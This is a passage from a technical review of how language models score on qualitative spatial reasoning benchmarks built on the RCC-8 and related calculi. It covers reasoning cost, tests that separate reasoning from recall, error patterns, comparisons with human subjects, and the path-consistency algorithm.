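The one large exception to the upward trend is GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. It got only 22% of QSTRBench right. GPT-5.1 was OpenAI's first model with "adaptive reasoning", meaning that it adjusts how much reasoning it does before answering. On this test it did almost none. It produced an average of 24 tokens per question, about enough to list a few relations in the required format, compared with 4,149 for GPT-5 and 1,845 for GPT-5.2 at default effort.

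GPT-5.1's score of 22% is not far above the 16% for a program that uses only converses and equality. Cohn and Blackwell suggest that OpenAI was still refining how the model judged a question's complexity. They tested GPT-5.1 only at its default setting, so the result reflects answers given straight away, and the model may do much better with more reasoning effort.

The two settings of GPT-5.2 give a cleaner comparison because only the effort level changed. High effort raised the output from 1,845 to 2,930 tokens per question and the overall score from 89% to 92%, removing about a quarter of the mistakes. A model that already writes out its working therefore gains something from writing more, but far less than the gap between GPT-5.1 and its neighbours suggests.

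Long output doesn't make up for a weak model, either. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote the most of any model, averaging 12,620 tokens per question, and got 36% right. DeepSeek-R1 scored twice as high with a little over half as many tokens.

Token counts can also be misleading because providers don't all report them the same way. Grok 4's recorded average is 25 tokens per question, almost the same as GPT-5.1's, yet Grok 4 had one of the best scores. Its count almost certainly leaves out hidden reasoning. Anyone testing a new model should set the reasoning effort explicitly where the service allows it and check whether the reported token counts include reasoning.

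### What the tests cost

Reasoning tokens are also most of the expense. The table shows the cost of one run of QSTRBench at the prices of January 2026.

| Model | Overall score | Output tokens per question | Cost of one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, high effort | 92% | 2,930 | $77.28 |
| GPT-5 | 90% | 4,149 | $77.19 |
| GPT-5.2, default effort | 89% | 1,845 | $49.82 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72% | 6,874 | $32.31 |
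| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 36% | 12,620 | $6.98 |
| GPT-5.1 | 22% | 24 | $2.70 |

Gaining the last three points of GPT-5.2's score thus increased the cost by 55%. The published cost for Grok 4 is only $9.68, but that figure has the same gap as its token count. If Grok 4 used as many tokens as GPT-5, a run would have cost about $121.

One run of o1 cost about $560, more than half of the $1,031 total for one run of every priced model. At the same rate, one run of the extended benchmark, which has 14,372 questions and varies the wording and notation, would cost around $4,500. Cohn and Blackwell ran the extended version only on o1, with funding from Microsoft.

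Models have become more accurate but in general also more expensive and slower. GPT-5 was an exception on price. It found 7,659 of the 7,844 relations in the composition key, compared with 5,627 for o1, at about a seventh of the cost. The trend is clearer for speed, with a median answer time of 0.3 seconds for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 226 seconds for DeepSeek-R1. Almost four minutes is too long for a robot that has to decide whether it can move, whereas a symbolic solver only has to look the composition up in a table.

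Testing RCC-8 alone costs much less, because GPT-5.2 used roughly a tenth as many tokens on an RCC-8 question as on an RCC-22 one. At high effort, it averaged 1,267 reasoning tokens on RCC-8 questions that involve TPPi, and fewer on those that involve TPP, DC or EQ. At that rate, all 80 questions would cost less than $2, and ten runs less than $20. An evaluator who cares only about RCC-8 therefore has little reason to stop at three runs with a model at this price.

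## How to tell reasoning from recall

The full RCC-8 composition table has been in print since 1997, and anyone can download it with the solver GQR, so a language model's training data probably includes it. A model that answers TPP ∘ EC correctly may have derived the answer from the definitions in the prompt, recalled it from the table, or recalled what the relations mean and derived the answer from that.

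Even recalling the composition table can be difficult. Cohn and Blackwell point out that papers mostly give compositions in tables and neighbouring relations in diagrams, which training may not process well. When a table is converted to running text, a cell is far from its row and column headings.

Researchers have tried several ways to make recall harder or useless, such as adding one letter to each relation name or testing calculi that few people have written about.

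### Disguised names

In 2023, Cohn tried the mildest disguise, repeating the composition questions with an X in front of every relation name, so that DC became XDC, and leaving out the sentence that said the relations belonged to RCC-8. ChatGPT-4's relation-by-relation score fell from 71.94% to 67.09%. Cohn ran each version only once and so couldn't tell whether the disguise or chance caused the drop. Both percentages are also approximate because the tallies behind them contain errors. The disguise hid little, since XNTPP still contains NTPP and the definitions were unchanged.

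In another part of the same study, the disguised names seemed to help. Cohn asked ChatGPT-4 for its preferred relation in each cell and compared its answers with people's choices in an earlier experiment. With the X names, agreement rose from 20 to 24 of the 49 cells, and impossible choices fell from seven to three.

In 2024, Cohn and Blackwell asked ChatGPT for eight words that weren't in the dictionary and used them to replace the RCC-8 relation names. For example, TPP became "zorpin" and TPPi became "dregly". They later found that "fablon", their word for DC, is a real sticky-backed material. The table gives the mean Jaccard index over 30 repeats.

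| Model | Composition, standard names | Composition, disguised | Neighbours, standard names | Neighbours, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
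| Random answers | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

Every model did worse on composition when the names were disguised. Claude's drop of 0.11 is far too large to be chance, while Gemini's drop of 0.02 is close to the margin of error. Under disguised names, only these two models beat a program that always lists every relation except EQ, which scores 0.48, and Gemini barely did. Cohn and Blackwell concluded that the models could not reason well about space from first principles.

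Claude's results on individual compositions are more mixed. Judged by its most common answer for each, Claude got 19 of the 49 compositions exactly right with standard names and 16 with invented ones, losing seven and gaining four. For PO ∘ PO, it correctly listed all eight relations under the standard names, but only DC, EC and PO under the invented ones. For TPPi ∘ TPP, it was right only with the invented names. If Claude had been recalling its answers from a memorised table, hiding the names should not have produced new correct ones.

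Disguising the names removes useful information as well as a memory cue. A reader can guess from the original names that TPPi is the converse of TPP and that NTPP is the non-tangential version. "Dregly" and "lufrex" contain no such hints, so somebody who had never heard of RCC-8 would find the disguised questions harder too. The drop therefore probably overstates how much the models relied on recall.

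The average score on the neighbour questions fell from 0.53 to 0.42 when the relations lost their informative names. This was a larger drop than for composition, and only Claude held steady. Cohn and Blackwell took this as a sign that the other models were more "parrot" than reasoner. But they also suspected that the literature rarely, if ever, spells out the RCC-8 neighbours in words. In that case the models had little text to repeat, and the loss of informative names explains the drop better than reliance on recall does.

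For QSTRBench, Cohn and Blackwell made up their replacement names for the relations more carefully. They used a program to generate words that imitated the letter sequences in Jane Austen's *Pride and Prejudice*, and kept only seven-letter words at least two single-letter changes away from any word in an English dictionary. DC became "asharge" and TPP became "mustide".

By 2025, the effect had almost disappeared in reasoning models. The table gives the mean Jaccard indices that Gardelakos and colleagues found for the 64 compositions with disguised names, and how far each differs from the same model's score with standard names.

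| Model | Disguised names | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 99.41% | −0.16 |
| Grok 3 mini | 98.68% | +0.47 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93.71% | −3.54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.21% | +8.66 |

Gemini's apparent gain comes from the questions on which it ran out of tokens under the standard names. Only DeepSeek-R1 dropped noticeably, by 3.5 points, which is small given that the researchers stopped repeating the test once the prediction intervals were 3–6 points wide.

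The models very likely had RCC-8 in their training, as Gardelakos and colleagues think the similar scores suggest. But the scores don't show this, because a model that works everything out from the definitions should also do equally well under any names.

The result was very different in their test of compass directions, where disguising the names lowered o3's score from 99.66% to 62.56% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 90.4% to 30.25%. The researchers attribute the drop to a lack of background information in the disguised prompt. If they are right, the drop is partly due to a less informative prompt, and evaluators who disguise names should check that the definitions still make sense without the original names.

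### Missing and swapped definitions

The extended version of QSTRBench provides the most varied evidence. In it, Cohn and Blackwell gave o1 the 80 RCC-8 questions in many forms, three times each, with strict scoring. Four of the forms are directly relevant to recall.

| What the prompt contained | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard names, no definitions | 0.81 |
| Standard names swapped around, definitions in prose | 0.80 |
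| Standard names, definitions as LaTeX formulas | 0.65 |
| Invented names, diagrams drawn in text | 0.53 |

One prompt gave the name RCC-8 and the number of relations, but not their names or definitions. To answer the question about DC ∘ DC, o1 needed the names of the other seven relations and the meanings of all eight. Its accuracy of 81%, against 1.6% for guessing, shows that it had learned RCC-8 in training. It could still have recalled only the definitions and worked out the compositions from them.

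When Gardelakos and colleagues left out the definitions of the compass directions, four reasoning models scored only 17–21%, even with partial credit. The researchers concluded that the models had not already learned that calculus. But as Cohn and Blackwell note, several calculi in the literature share its name, so the models may have used a different one.

**Swapped names.** The prompt swapped the meanings of the standard relation names, exchanging EQ with EC, DC with PO, TPP with NTPPi, and TPPi with NTPP. For example, PO(x,y) now meant that x and y were disconnected. The prompt also called RCC-8 only "the calculus of interest in this question".

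A model that recited the usual answers would get only 10 of the 80 questions (12.5%) right on this version. It would get all eight converses right, because the exchange turns each pair of converses into another such pair. It would also get DC ∘ DC and PO ∘ PO right, because both compositions allow all eight relations. It would get every other composition and all eight neighbour questions wrong. Since o1 got 80%, it must have used the definitions in the prompt instead of the usual meanings.

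However, o1 could have answered without reasoning about regions, by matching the new meaning of "PO" to DC, looking up the answer in a memorised table and translating it back. Cohn and Blackwell allow for this when they say that o1 may have exploited similarities between their wording and that of the literature. The same is possible when the relations have invented names and ordinary prose definitions, a change that made little difference to o1's score.

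**LaTeX formulas.** When the definitions were written in LaTeX, o1 scored below the 0.81 it got with no definitions. Cohn and Blackwell suggest that LaTeX code hides the underlying concepts and is rarer in the training data. The logic itself wasn't the obstacle, because o1 had no such trouble with the same formulas in ordinary symbols. The LaTeX prompt also named RCC-8 and used the standard names, so o1 could have matched 0.81 by ignoring the formulas. Its lower score suggests that it tried to use them and misread some. A drop caused by unfamiliar notation is therefore not evidence of recall, and this one is slight evidence of reasoning.

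### Diagrams drawn in text

The version with the lowest score replaced the definitions with strings of characters. X marks space that only x occupies, Y marks space that only y occupies, B marks space that both occupy, and a tilde marks empty space. For example, NTPP is YBBY, and DC is XXXX~YYYY or YYYY~XXXX.

With the standard names, these diagrams lowered o1's accuracy on RCC-8 only a little. With invented names, its accuracy was 0.53. Cohn and Blackwell know of no papers that describe RCC-8 this way, so o1 could get little help from its training. They infer that o1 is less able to reason with such diagrams.

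The first of two problems with the diagrams is that they show intervals on a line, whereas the answer key is for regions in general. For one-piece intervals, EC ∘ EC has four relations instead of six, and EC ∘ PO and PO ∘ EC no longer include EC. The other 61 cells stay the same, so a model that took the line literally would get only three of the 80 questions wrong for that reason.

The second problem could have a much larger effect. The prompt shows DC both ways round, but EC and PO only with x on the left. A reader who assumed the diagrams were complete would take EC to mean that x touches y from the left. EC ∘ EC would then contain only DC, because x would be to the left of y and y to the left of z. A reader can tell from the name EC that the order doesn't matter, but not from "veniend". Part of the drop may come from unclear diagrams. Drawing both orders, or stating that mirror images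 count, would fix this.

### The same table in other words

A system that can reason with a set of relations should be able to use them when they are described differently. The 9-intersection model is a natural test because its converses and compositions match those of RCC-8 exactly. Only the neighbour questions have different correct answers, so they have to be left out of the comparison.

Most models did worse with the 9-intersection description than with RCC-8. Of the 33 sets of results in QSTRBench, 25 had every RCC-8 converse right, but only nine had every 9-intersection converse right. Cohn and Blackwell suggest that the grids of intersections obscure the idea of a converse. The names probably matter as well. In RCC-8, adding or removing an "i" gives the converse of every proper-part relation, but with the 9-intersection names a model has to know that "covers" is the converse of "coveredBy".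 GPT-4o answered one 9-intersection question with EC, which is an RCC-8 name.

Cohn and Blackwell's conclusion that the models can't generalise across representations fits many of them, but not the best. At high effort, GPT-5.2 got 190 of 192 compositions right in the 9-intersection model and 191 of 192 in RCC-8. Its two errors in the 9-intersection model were on "meet" followed by "covers" and "covers" followed by "overlap". It missed each of these once in three runs, but always got the matching RCC-8 questions right.

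The high score also doesn't prove that GPT-5.2 transferred anything. Egenhofer published work on composition in this spatial model in the early 1990s, so its composition table may be in the training data too.

### Little-known and new calculi

RCC-22 is a better test for telling reasoning from recall because so little has been written about it. Cohn and Blackwell were the first to publish its composition table, although GQR already included the table for the closely related RCC-23.

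The two kinds of question give conflicting evidence. Over three runs, GPT-5.2 at high effort got 11 of 66 neighbour answers right. Ten of those were about TPP, TPPi, NTPP, NTPPi or EQ, which have the same neighbours in RCC-22 as in RCC-8. It got only one answer right about the other 17 relations. It also gave RCC-8 names where it needed RCC-22 ones 11 times. One would expect these results from a model that fell back on RCC-8, but the questions about the other 17 relations were also harder, because each has between four and fifteen neighbours.

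GPT-5.2 answered about four in five RCC-22 composition questions correctly. Luck can't explain this, because 22 relations allow more than four million possible answers to each question. A model is also unlikely to have memorised the 484 cells of such an obscure table. o1 did best on RCC-22 when the relation names were invented. Cohn and Blackwell suggest that being forced to reason may have helped, but they aren't certain.

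An evaluator can go further and make up a calculus, for example by merging RCC-8 relations in an unusual combination. A relation called "flush" could cover EC, TPP and TPPi, so that it holds when two regions touch without overlapping, or when one is a proper part of the other and touches its boundary. The new calculus would have six relations: DC, flush, PO, NTPP, NTPPi and EQ.

The answer key comes from merging cells, as for RCC-5. For flush ∘ NTPP, there are three cells to combine:

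- EC ∘ NTPP = {PO, TPP, NTPP}
- TPP ∘ NTPP = {NTPP}
- TPPi ∘ NTPP = {PO, TPP, NTPP}

Together they give {PO, flush, NTPP}. A model that has memorized the RCC-8 table could use it here, but it would have to find the right cells and combine them.

### Keeping the questions out of training data

New names and new calculi help separate reasoning from recall only until they appear in training data. In 2024, Cohn and Blackwell encrypted their data before putting it online, so that programs collecting training text wouldn't pick up the questions and answers. They published the password in the accompanying instructions, so other researchers, or anyone else, can still decrypt the data. They also noted that commercial services may train on users' conversations. When a later version of such a model improves, outsiders can't tell whether it reasons better or has seen the test. Cohn and Blackwell never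 told the models whether their answers were correct, which limits what a company could learn from those conversations.

In 2026, they published everything, including the questions, the answer keys and every reply. They were following a 2023 call, which Cohn co-wrote, for evaluators to publish results question by question. Readers can use this material to recalculate scores and check suspicious answers. Its release can't have affected the published results, because the newest model in the benchmark came out about five months before the paper.

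Later models may have seen the published files. This would mainly weaken the disguised versions of the test, because the invented names "asharge" and "mustide" now appear online next to the correct answers. The standard RCC-8 questions are less affected, since the composition table was already public. Evaluators should therefore generate new names for each test, which a short program can do, and keep them private until the test is over.

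### Parrots and definitions

In 2021, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues described language models as "stochastic parrots", systems that string together likely sequences of words without understanding them. On this view, a model given an RCC-8 problem would repeat answers it has seen next to the names of the relations.

That description doesn't fit o1 or the reasoning models of 2025. A model that only parroted its training data would have scored about 12.5% with the swapped names, and its score would have dropped much more than theirs did with invented names. The description fits the models of 2024 somewhat better, though the loss of informative names could also explain their drops.

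GPT-5.1 got 22% of QSTRBench right with almost no working, while GPT-5, released only three months earlier, reasoned at length and got 90%. The two models probably learned from much the same text, so if they had memorized the answers, GPT-5.1 should have gotten many more right. The comparison covers all nine calculi, so it is weaker evidence about RCC-8, the best documented of the spatial ones. An evaluator could settle the question for RCC-8 by asking its questions twice, once with room for working and once without.

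A model might also recognise RCC-8 even when the relation names are changed, and then use what it remembers. This is harder to rule out. The model o1 scored similarly with no definitions, ordinary definitions and swapped names, which fits this explanation well. The scores fit equally well if o1 worked out each answer from definitions it remembered or read.

To separate reasoning from recall, the prompt has to change the facts, not just the names. For example, it could keep RCC-8's names and definitions but say that every region is a single interval on a straight line. The correct answer for EC ∘ EC then leaves out EC and PO, which a model relying on the published composition table would include. Only three cells of the table change in this way, so the evaluator would need to ask about each one many times, with the other 61 as a control.

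## What the errors show, and how they compare with people's

Two models can get the same score but make different mistakes. One may misread a single relation every time, while the other makes scattered errors. To tell these patterns apart, an evaluator has to sort the wrong answers by type, which requires only the saved replies and the answer key.

A good way to start is to calculate precision and recall for each relation. Precision is how often the model is right when it answers with that relation, and recall is how often it gives that relation when it is the correct answer. *Large Language and Reasoning Models are Shallow Disjunctive Reasoners* (2025) reports both for a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-14B on problems longer than a single composition. The model found nine of the ten DC cases (recall 0.90) but only one of the five NTPP cases (0.20), although it was right whenever it answered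 NTPP. It found all three EC cases, but half of its EC answers were wrong (precision 0.50). With so few cases per relation, these figures can reveal only large weaknesses.

*Foundation Models for Geospatial Reasoning* (2025) also compares missing answers with wrongly given ones to check whether a model confuses two relations more often in one direction than the other, for example by writing PO for TPP more often than TPP for PO.

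### Converses

In the RCC-8 answer key, TPP, NTPP, TPPi and NTPPi are each possible in 21 of the 49 compositions that don't have EQ as an input. A model that answered correctly would therefore name all four equally often. In the 2024 study by Cohn and Blackwell, the models named TPPi and NTPPi less often than TPP and NTPP.

ChatGPT-4 showed an extreme form of this in 2023. When Cohn asked for its single preferred relation in each of the 49 compositions, it never chose TPPi or NTPPi, although four of the compositions allow no other relation. When every relation name had an X in front of it, the model chose these two relations five times and was right each time. It could evidently use them, though the difference between the two results may be partly chance.

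The model's working can show where such a mistake arises. For TPPi ∘ TPPi, ChatGPT-4 correctly inferred that z is part of x, then answered TPP(x,z), which puts x inside z. For EC ∘ NTPPi, it took NTPPi(y,z) to mean that y is inside z, so it started from the wrong arrangement.

An evaluator can count mistakes of direction by replacing each impossible relation with its converse and checking the answer key again. Cohn counted seven impossible choices under the standard names, but the published table contains an eighth, EC for EC ∘ NTPP. The four categories in the paper's tally add up to 48 compositions instead of 49. Five of the eight impossible choices become possible when replaced by their converses.

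Recent models still show the problem to a lesser degree. Cohn and Blackwell found that GPT-5.2, at high reasoning effort, gave the right neighbours for TPP in all three runs but for TPPi in only one, although the two questions are the same with the regions swapped. It also used more reasoning tokens on the converse relations.

| RCC-8 questions involving | Mean reasoning tokens (± standard deviation) | RCC-5 questions involving | Mean reasoning tokens (± standard deviation) |
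|---|---|---|---|
| TPPi | 1,267 ± 909 | PPi | 496 ± 434 |
| TPP | 1,053 ± 896 | PP | 304 ± 209 |
| DC | 686 ± 623 | DR | 401 ± 366 |
| EQ | 132 ± 174 | EQ | 96 ± 70 |

The spread is wide and only 17 of the 80 questions involve each relation, so the gap between TPPi and TPP could easily be chance. The gap between PPi and PP is less likely to be chance. Cohn and Blackwell call its cause unclear. It may be that definitions usually present the converse as the original relation with the regions swapped, which adds a step to every question.

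### Missing and extra relations

In 28 of the 33 sets of results in QSTRBench, the composition answers left out more relations than they wrongly added. Among the six best, only Grok 4 followed this pattern, and the other five wrongly added more relations than they left out. The table gives the counts for one run of the composition questions.

| Model | Extra | Missing | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
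| GPT-5.2, high effort | 245 | 138 | 96.9% | 98.2% |
| GPT-5.2, default effort | 493 | 152 | 94.0% | 98.1% |
| Grok 4 | 76 | 331 | 99.0% | 95.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 396 | 2,684 | 92.9% | 65.8% |
| GPT-4o | 1,061 | 6,111 | 62.0% | 22.1% |

High reasoning effort halved the number of extra relations in GPT-5.2's answers but hardly changed the number of missing ones. The additional reasoning seems to have mainly ruled out impossible relations. Extra relations cause a solver fewer problems than missing ones, so GPT-5.2's errors are less harmful to a solver than Grok 4's.

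These counts cover all nine calculi, and most of the questions come from RCC-22 and INDU, so the counts can't show whether a model adds or leaves out more relations on RCC-8. The tendency also differs between tasks. On neighbour questions, the same five models left out more relations than they added, and Grok 4 did the reverse.

Single questions can reveal more than total scores. In RCC-5, if x is a proper part of y and y is a proper part of z, then x is always a proper part of z, so PP ∘ PP is just PP. Four models got this wrong. GPT-4o answered PP and EQ, which would allow a region to equal one that strictly contains it. Gemini 2.5 Flash also included DR and PO, so its answer allowed x to lie completely outside z.

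### Do models misunderstand equality?

Compositions with EQ should be easy, but only five of the 33 sets of results had all of them right: those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3, Grok 4 and GPT-5.2 at both effort levels. A perfect score is hard to get, though, because QSTRBench has 195 such questions across its nine calculi. A model that got each one right 99% of the time would answer all 195 correctly only about 14% of the time.

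On the neighbour questions, GPT-5.2 at high effort never listed EQ as a neighbour of PO, in either RCC-8 or RCC-5, though it always listed the other neighbours correctly. Of GPT-5's 13 wrong neighbour answers in RCC-8, nine wrongly included or omitted EQ. Cohn and Blackwell conclude that models "seem to fundamentally misunderstand the idea of identity".

However, the published graphs disagree about these edges. GPT-5.2's answer for PO matches the eight-edge graph, so the model may have recalled that graph or reasoned in a similar way.

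The prompt weakens this objection, however, because it defines neighbours by continuous change, not by topological distance. Sliding alone is enough to make PO and EQ neighbours, so the unclear word "deform" doesn't excuse this omission.

GPT-5.2's answers also conflict with each other. In one of the three RCC-8 runs, it listed all five neighbours of EQ, including PO. A continuous change can run backwards, so if PO is a neighbour of EQ, EQ must also be a neighbour of PO, whichever graph is right.

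For GPT-5, the disagreement between graphs explains even less. In eight of its 13 wrong answers, it listed every correct neighbour and then added others. The graphs with eight and seven edges have fewer links than the key, so they can't account for the additions. If nine of the 13 wrong answers involved EQ, at least four of those eight must have wrongly added it. That error is possible only when listing the neighbours of DC, EC or EQ itself, because EQ is a correct neighbour of the other five relations.

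The mistakes are therefore real, but "fundamentally misunderstand" is too strong a description of the best models. GPT-5.2 got every composition with EQ right, in all nine calculi and at both effort levels. It can work out what follows when two regions are equal, but it is unreliable when reasoning about how regions become or stop being equal.

ChatGPT-4's five mistakes in 2023 were also one-way. It said that NTPP could turn directly into EQ but not that EQ could turn directly into NTPP, and did the same with NTPPi. In one of the other three, it listed DC as a neighbour of PO but not PO as a neighbour of DC. Checking whether each link appeared in both directions would have flagged all five without an answer key.

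### Invalid names and changing answers

In ten of the 33 sets of RCC-8 results, the model sometimes did not follow the required format or used an invalid relation name. Names such as TPPPi look like spelling mistakes, but others suggest a misunderstanding. On questions about INDU, the calculus of time intervals and their lengths, models answered "D>" 174 times. This answer would mean that an interval is longer than one that contains it, which is impossible. GPT-5.1 used it 27 times and GPT-5.2 never did. An evaluator should therefore count misspelled names separately from names for impossible relations.

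Repeating the questions helps separate occasional mistakes from recurring ones. At high effort, GPT-5.2 made nine composition mistakes on INDU over three runs, but it answered each of those questions correctly in the other two runs. Taking the most common of the three answers would have corrected all nine. On the RCC-8 neighbour questions, the same method would have corrected its answer for EC, which was right in two runs, but not its answers for EQ and TPPi, which were right in one run each, or PO, which was never right.

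### What people choose

The main human evidence on RCC-8 compositions comes from an experiment that Marco Ragni, Bolormaa Tseden and Markus Knauff published in 2007. They tested 20 German-speaking students in Freiburg and 20 Mongolian-speaking students in Ulaanbaatar. After learning the relations from pictures and descriptions, the students read statements such as "The blue circle is within the green circle" and "The green circle overlaps the red circle". They then had to give a relation between the blue and red circles without drawing anything.

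There were 37 problems, one for each composition without EQ that allows more than one relation. The German speakers gave a possible relation 93% of the time and the Mongolian speakers 85%. A high score was easy to get, because PO is possible in 33 of the 37 problems, and answering PO every time would score 89%.

The students were asked for only one relation, and they tended to choose the same one. Cohn reports that the share choosing the most popular relation ranged from 30% to 87.5% across problems. The table compares some of their choices with ChatGPT-4's under the standard names.

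| Composition | People's favourite | Share of people | ChatGPT-4's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| DC ∘ EC | DC | 87.5% | DC |
| EC ∘ NTPP | PO | 60% | EC (impossible) |
| TPPi ∘ TPP | EQ | 47.5% | PO |
| NTPPi ∘ NTPP | EQ | 42.5% | NTPP |
| TPP ∘ TPPi | EQ | 40% | DC |
| PO ∘ TPPi | DC and PO (tied) | 30% each | PO |

DC was possible in 23 of the problems. People clearly preferred it in 17, and it tied for first place in two. The exceptions were the four problems in which x and z are both inside y, where people preferred EQ or PO. German and Mongolian speakers differed slightly. When DC was impossible but both PO and NTPPi were possible, German speakers leaned towards NTPPi and Mongolian speakers towards PO.

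According to the theory of preferred mental models, people make such choices because they first build a single mental picture that fits the statements, usually the simplest one. They then read a conclusion off it and change the picture only if they need to look for alternatives. The students had to name only one relation, so they could stop at the first picture.

Ragni and colleagues suggest that separate regions are simpler to picture because people have only two things to keep in mind, while partly overlapping regions add a third, the shared area. They attribute the choice of EQ to a tendency to treat x and z as the same region when a relation is followed by its converse.

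People's mistakes differed from ChatGPT-4's. The Mongolian speakers gave 109 impossible answers, 45 of which were DC. For TPPi ∘ TPPi, where z must be inside x, 14 of the 40 students in the two groups answered DC or EC, and only four made ChatGPT-4's mistake of putting x inside z. People also did not avoid the converses, choosing TPPi or NTPPi 152 times over all the problems and TPP or NTPP 127 times.

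### Whether people distinguish eight relations

The preference experiment taught people the eight relations, so it can't show whether they would make the same distinctions unprompted. In *A Cognitive Assessment of Topological Spatial Relations* (1997), Knauff, Rauh and Renz tested this by asking 20 students to sort 96 pictures of a red and a blue circle into as many groups of similar pictures as they liked. A computer program had varied the circles' sizes and positions at random within each relation.

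The researchers then measured how often the students put each pair of pictures in the same group. A cluster analysis, which repeatedly joins the most similar items, first grouped all the pictures of each RCC-8 relation together. The later joins did not produce the RCC-5 groups. Students therefore seemed to notice whether boundaries touch, which RCC-5 ignores. Of the students' descriptions of their groups, 95% mentioned topological features such as contact and containment, alone or with other features.

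The next joins put TPP with TPPi and NTPP with NTPPi. Knauff and colleagues think that the students judged each picture as a whole, without treating one circle as the reference for the other. The students were not asked which circle was inside which, so this grouping is not the same mistake as ChatGPT-4's. It does suggest that the order of the regions, which people and models must track in RCC-8 notation, matters less when people look at a picture.

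Circles are an easy case, with no holes or separate parts, and 20 students from one university are a small sample. Lovett and Forbus propose in *Computing Human-Like Qualitative Topological Relations via Visual Routines* that people use only three basic relations: contains, intersects and overlaps with. They report that these were enough to explain people's judgements in a pilot experiment. The sorting study supports RCC-8 over RCC-5 as a description of how people group such pictures, but it doesn't show that people think in exactly eight relations.

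### How closely models match people

In the 2024 study by Cohn and Blackwell, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the relation people chose most often in 21 of the 37 problems, while GPT-3.5 Turbo chose 17 impossible relations. In 2023, Cohn reported 20 matches out of 49 for ChatGPT-4, but 12 of those 49 compositions allow only one relation and were not in the human experiment. The figure below comes from comparing the two published tables on the other 37. Ties are problems in which two relations were equally popular.

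| Answers | Matches with people's favourite, out of 37 | If ties also count |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4, standard names | 17 | 18 |
| DC every time | 17 | 19 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21 | – |
| DC if possible, otherwise PO | 25 | 27 |

ChatGPT-4 did no better than a program that always answers DC. Claude did slightly better, but a simple rule applied with a composition table beats both.

A model shouldn't be expected to match the group's favourite answer on every problem, because individual people don't. On average over the 37 problems, about 56% of participants chose the favourite, so a typical participant matched it in about 21 problems, the same number as Claude. Claude's choices were thus about as typical as one person's, but it may have reached them differently. ChatGPT-4 sometimes called its choice "cautious" or "safest", whereas the theory of mental models explains people's choices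 by simplicity.

The number of impossible answers ChatGPT-4 gave was also within the human range. It gave four on the 37 problems, compared with averages of 2.8 for the German speakers and 5.5 for the Mongolian speakers. Its other four impossible answers were for compositions with only one possible relation, which the students never saw.

None of this shows how people would do on the test that models now take, because the students gave one relation per problem, while models have to list every possible one. If people usually stop at the first mental picture they form, they would probably leave relations out, but these experiments didn't measure how many. The comparisons also include no models newer than 2024.

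No study has yet compared people and current models directly on the full composition table, as Cohn called for in 2023. Both would need the same definitions and wording, and both would give a preferred relation before listing all the possible ones. Some of the people should be allowed to draw, since Cohn notes that pencil and paper are the natural way to work out such a table. The results would show whether GPT-5's near-perfect composition score is above what a careful person can achieve, and whether people and models miss the same relations.

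## Testing longer chains and whole networks of relations

A single composition combines two facts about three regions. RCC-8 has only 64 such questions, so a model can answer them from a memorised table. Longer problems can't be answered this way. A chain of nine relations can take 8⁹ forms, about 134 million, and no published table lists the answers. A model has to apply the composition table repeatedly and often combine what several chains imply about the same two regions.

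Researchers usually write such a problem as a constraint network, a set of regions with the relations known or allowed between pairs of them.

### Two paths to one answer

Take four regions with these relations: EC(x,y), TPP(y,z), TPP(x,w) and EC(w,z). The question is how x relates to z. Two paths lead from x to z, and each gives a set of possible relations:

- Through y: EC ∘ TPP = {EC, PO, TPP, NTPP}
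- Through w: TPP ∘ EC = {DC, EC}

The true relation must be in both sets, so it must be EC, the only one they share. For example, x could be Bavaria, y the Austrian state of Tyrol, z Austria and w Germany. Bavaria touches Tyrol, which reaches the edge of Austria, so Bavaria touches or overlaps Austria. Bavaria is also part of Germany, which only touches Austria, so Bavaria can't overlap Austria. Both paths are needed to conclude that Bavaria touches Austria.

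If the last relation were DC(w,z), the path through w would allow only DC, which the path through y excludes. No relation would remain, so the network would be inconsistent, meaning that no four regions could satisfy all the statements.

On a longer path, the intermediate result is usually a set of relations. To add a link, a solver composes each relation in the set with the new one and combines the results. For example, {DC, EC} followed by TPP gives {DC, EC, PO, TPP, NTPP}, so one more link increases the possible relations from two to five. Once a path allows all eight relations, no further link can narrow the set, so most long paths on their own give little information about how their endpoints are related.

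### Compose, intersect, repeat

The general procedure, also called path consistency or algebraic closure, applies the same two operations to every group of three regions. Renz and Nebel (2011) give the following version in *Efficient Methods for Qualitative Spatial Reasoning*.

1. For every pair of regions i and j, write down the set Rᵢⱼ of relations allowed between them. If the problem says nothing about the pair, allow all eight.
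2. Put every group of three regions on a to-do list.
3. Take a group off the list and replace Rᵢⱼ with Rᵢⱼ ∩ (Rᵢₖ ∘ Rₖⱼ), which keeps only the relations that the route through k also allows.
4. If Rᵢⱼ is now empty, stop. The network is inconsistent.
5. If Rᵢⱼ has become smaller, update Rⱼᵢ with the converses and put the groups that include both i and j back on the list.
6. Repeat from step 3 until the list is empty.

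In the example, the procedure also finds that Tyrol touches Germany, because it works on all pairs, not just the one in the question.

The running time is O(n³) for n regions, so doubling the number of regions multiplies the work by about eight. There are about n²/2 pairs, each pair's set can shrink at most eight times, and each time it shrinks about 2n groups go back on the list, for a total of at most about 8n³ steps. A problem with three separate nine-step paths has 26 regions and needs at most about 140,000 steps, which a computer can do almost instantly.

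An empty set always proves that a network is inconsistent, but the absence of one proves consistency only for some kinds of network. These include networks in which every stated relation is a single base relation, as in the example. Khalid and Schockaert (2024), in *Systematic Relational Reasoning With Epistemic Graph Neural Networks*, state that each remaining set then contains exactly the relations that are still possible. The procedure can therefore supply an answer key for these networks that is as exact as the composition table is for single questions.

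### When the statements contain "or"

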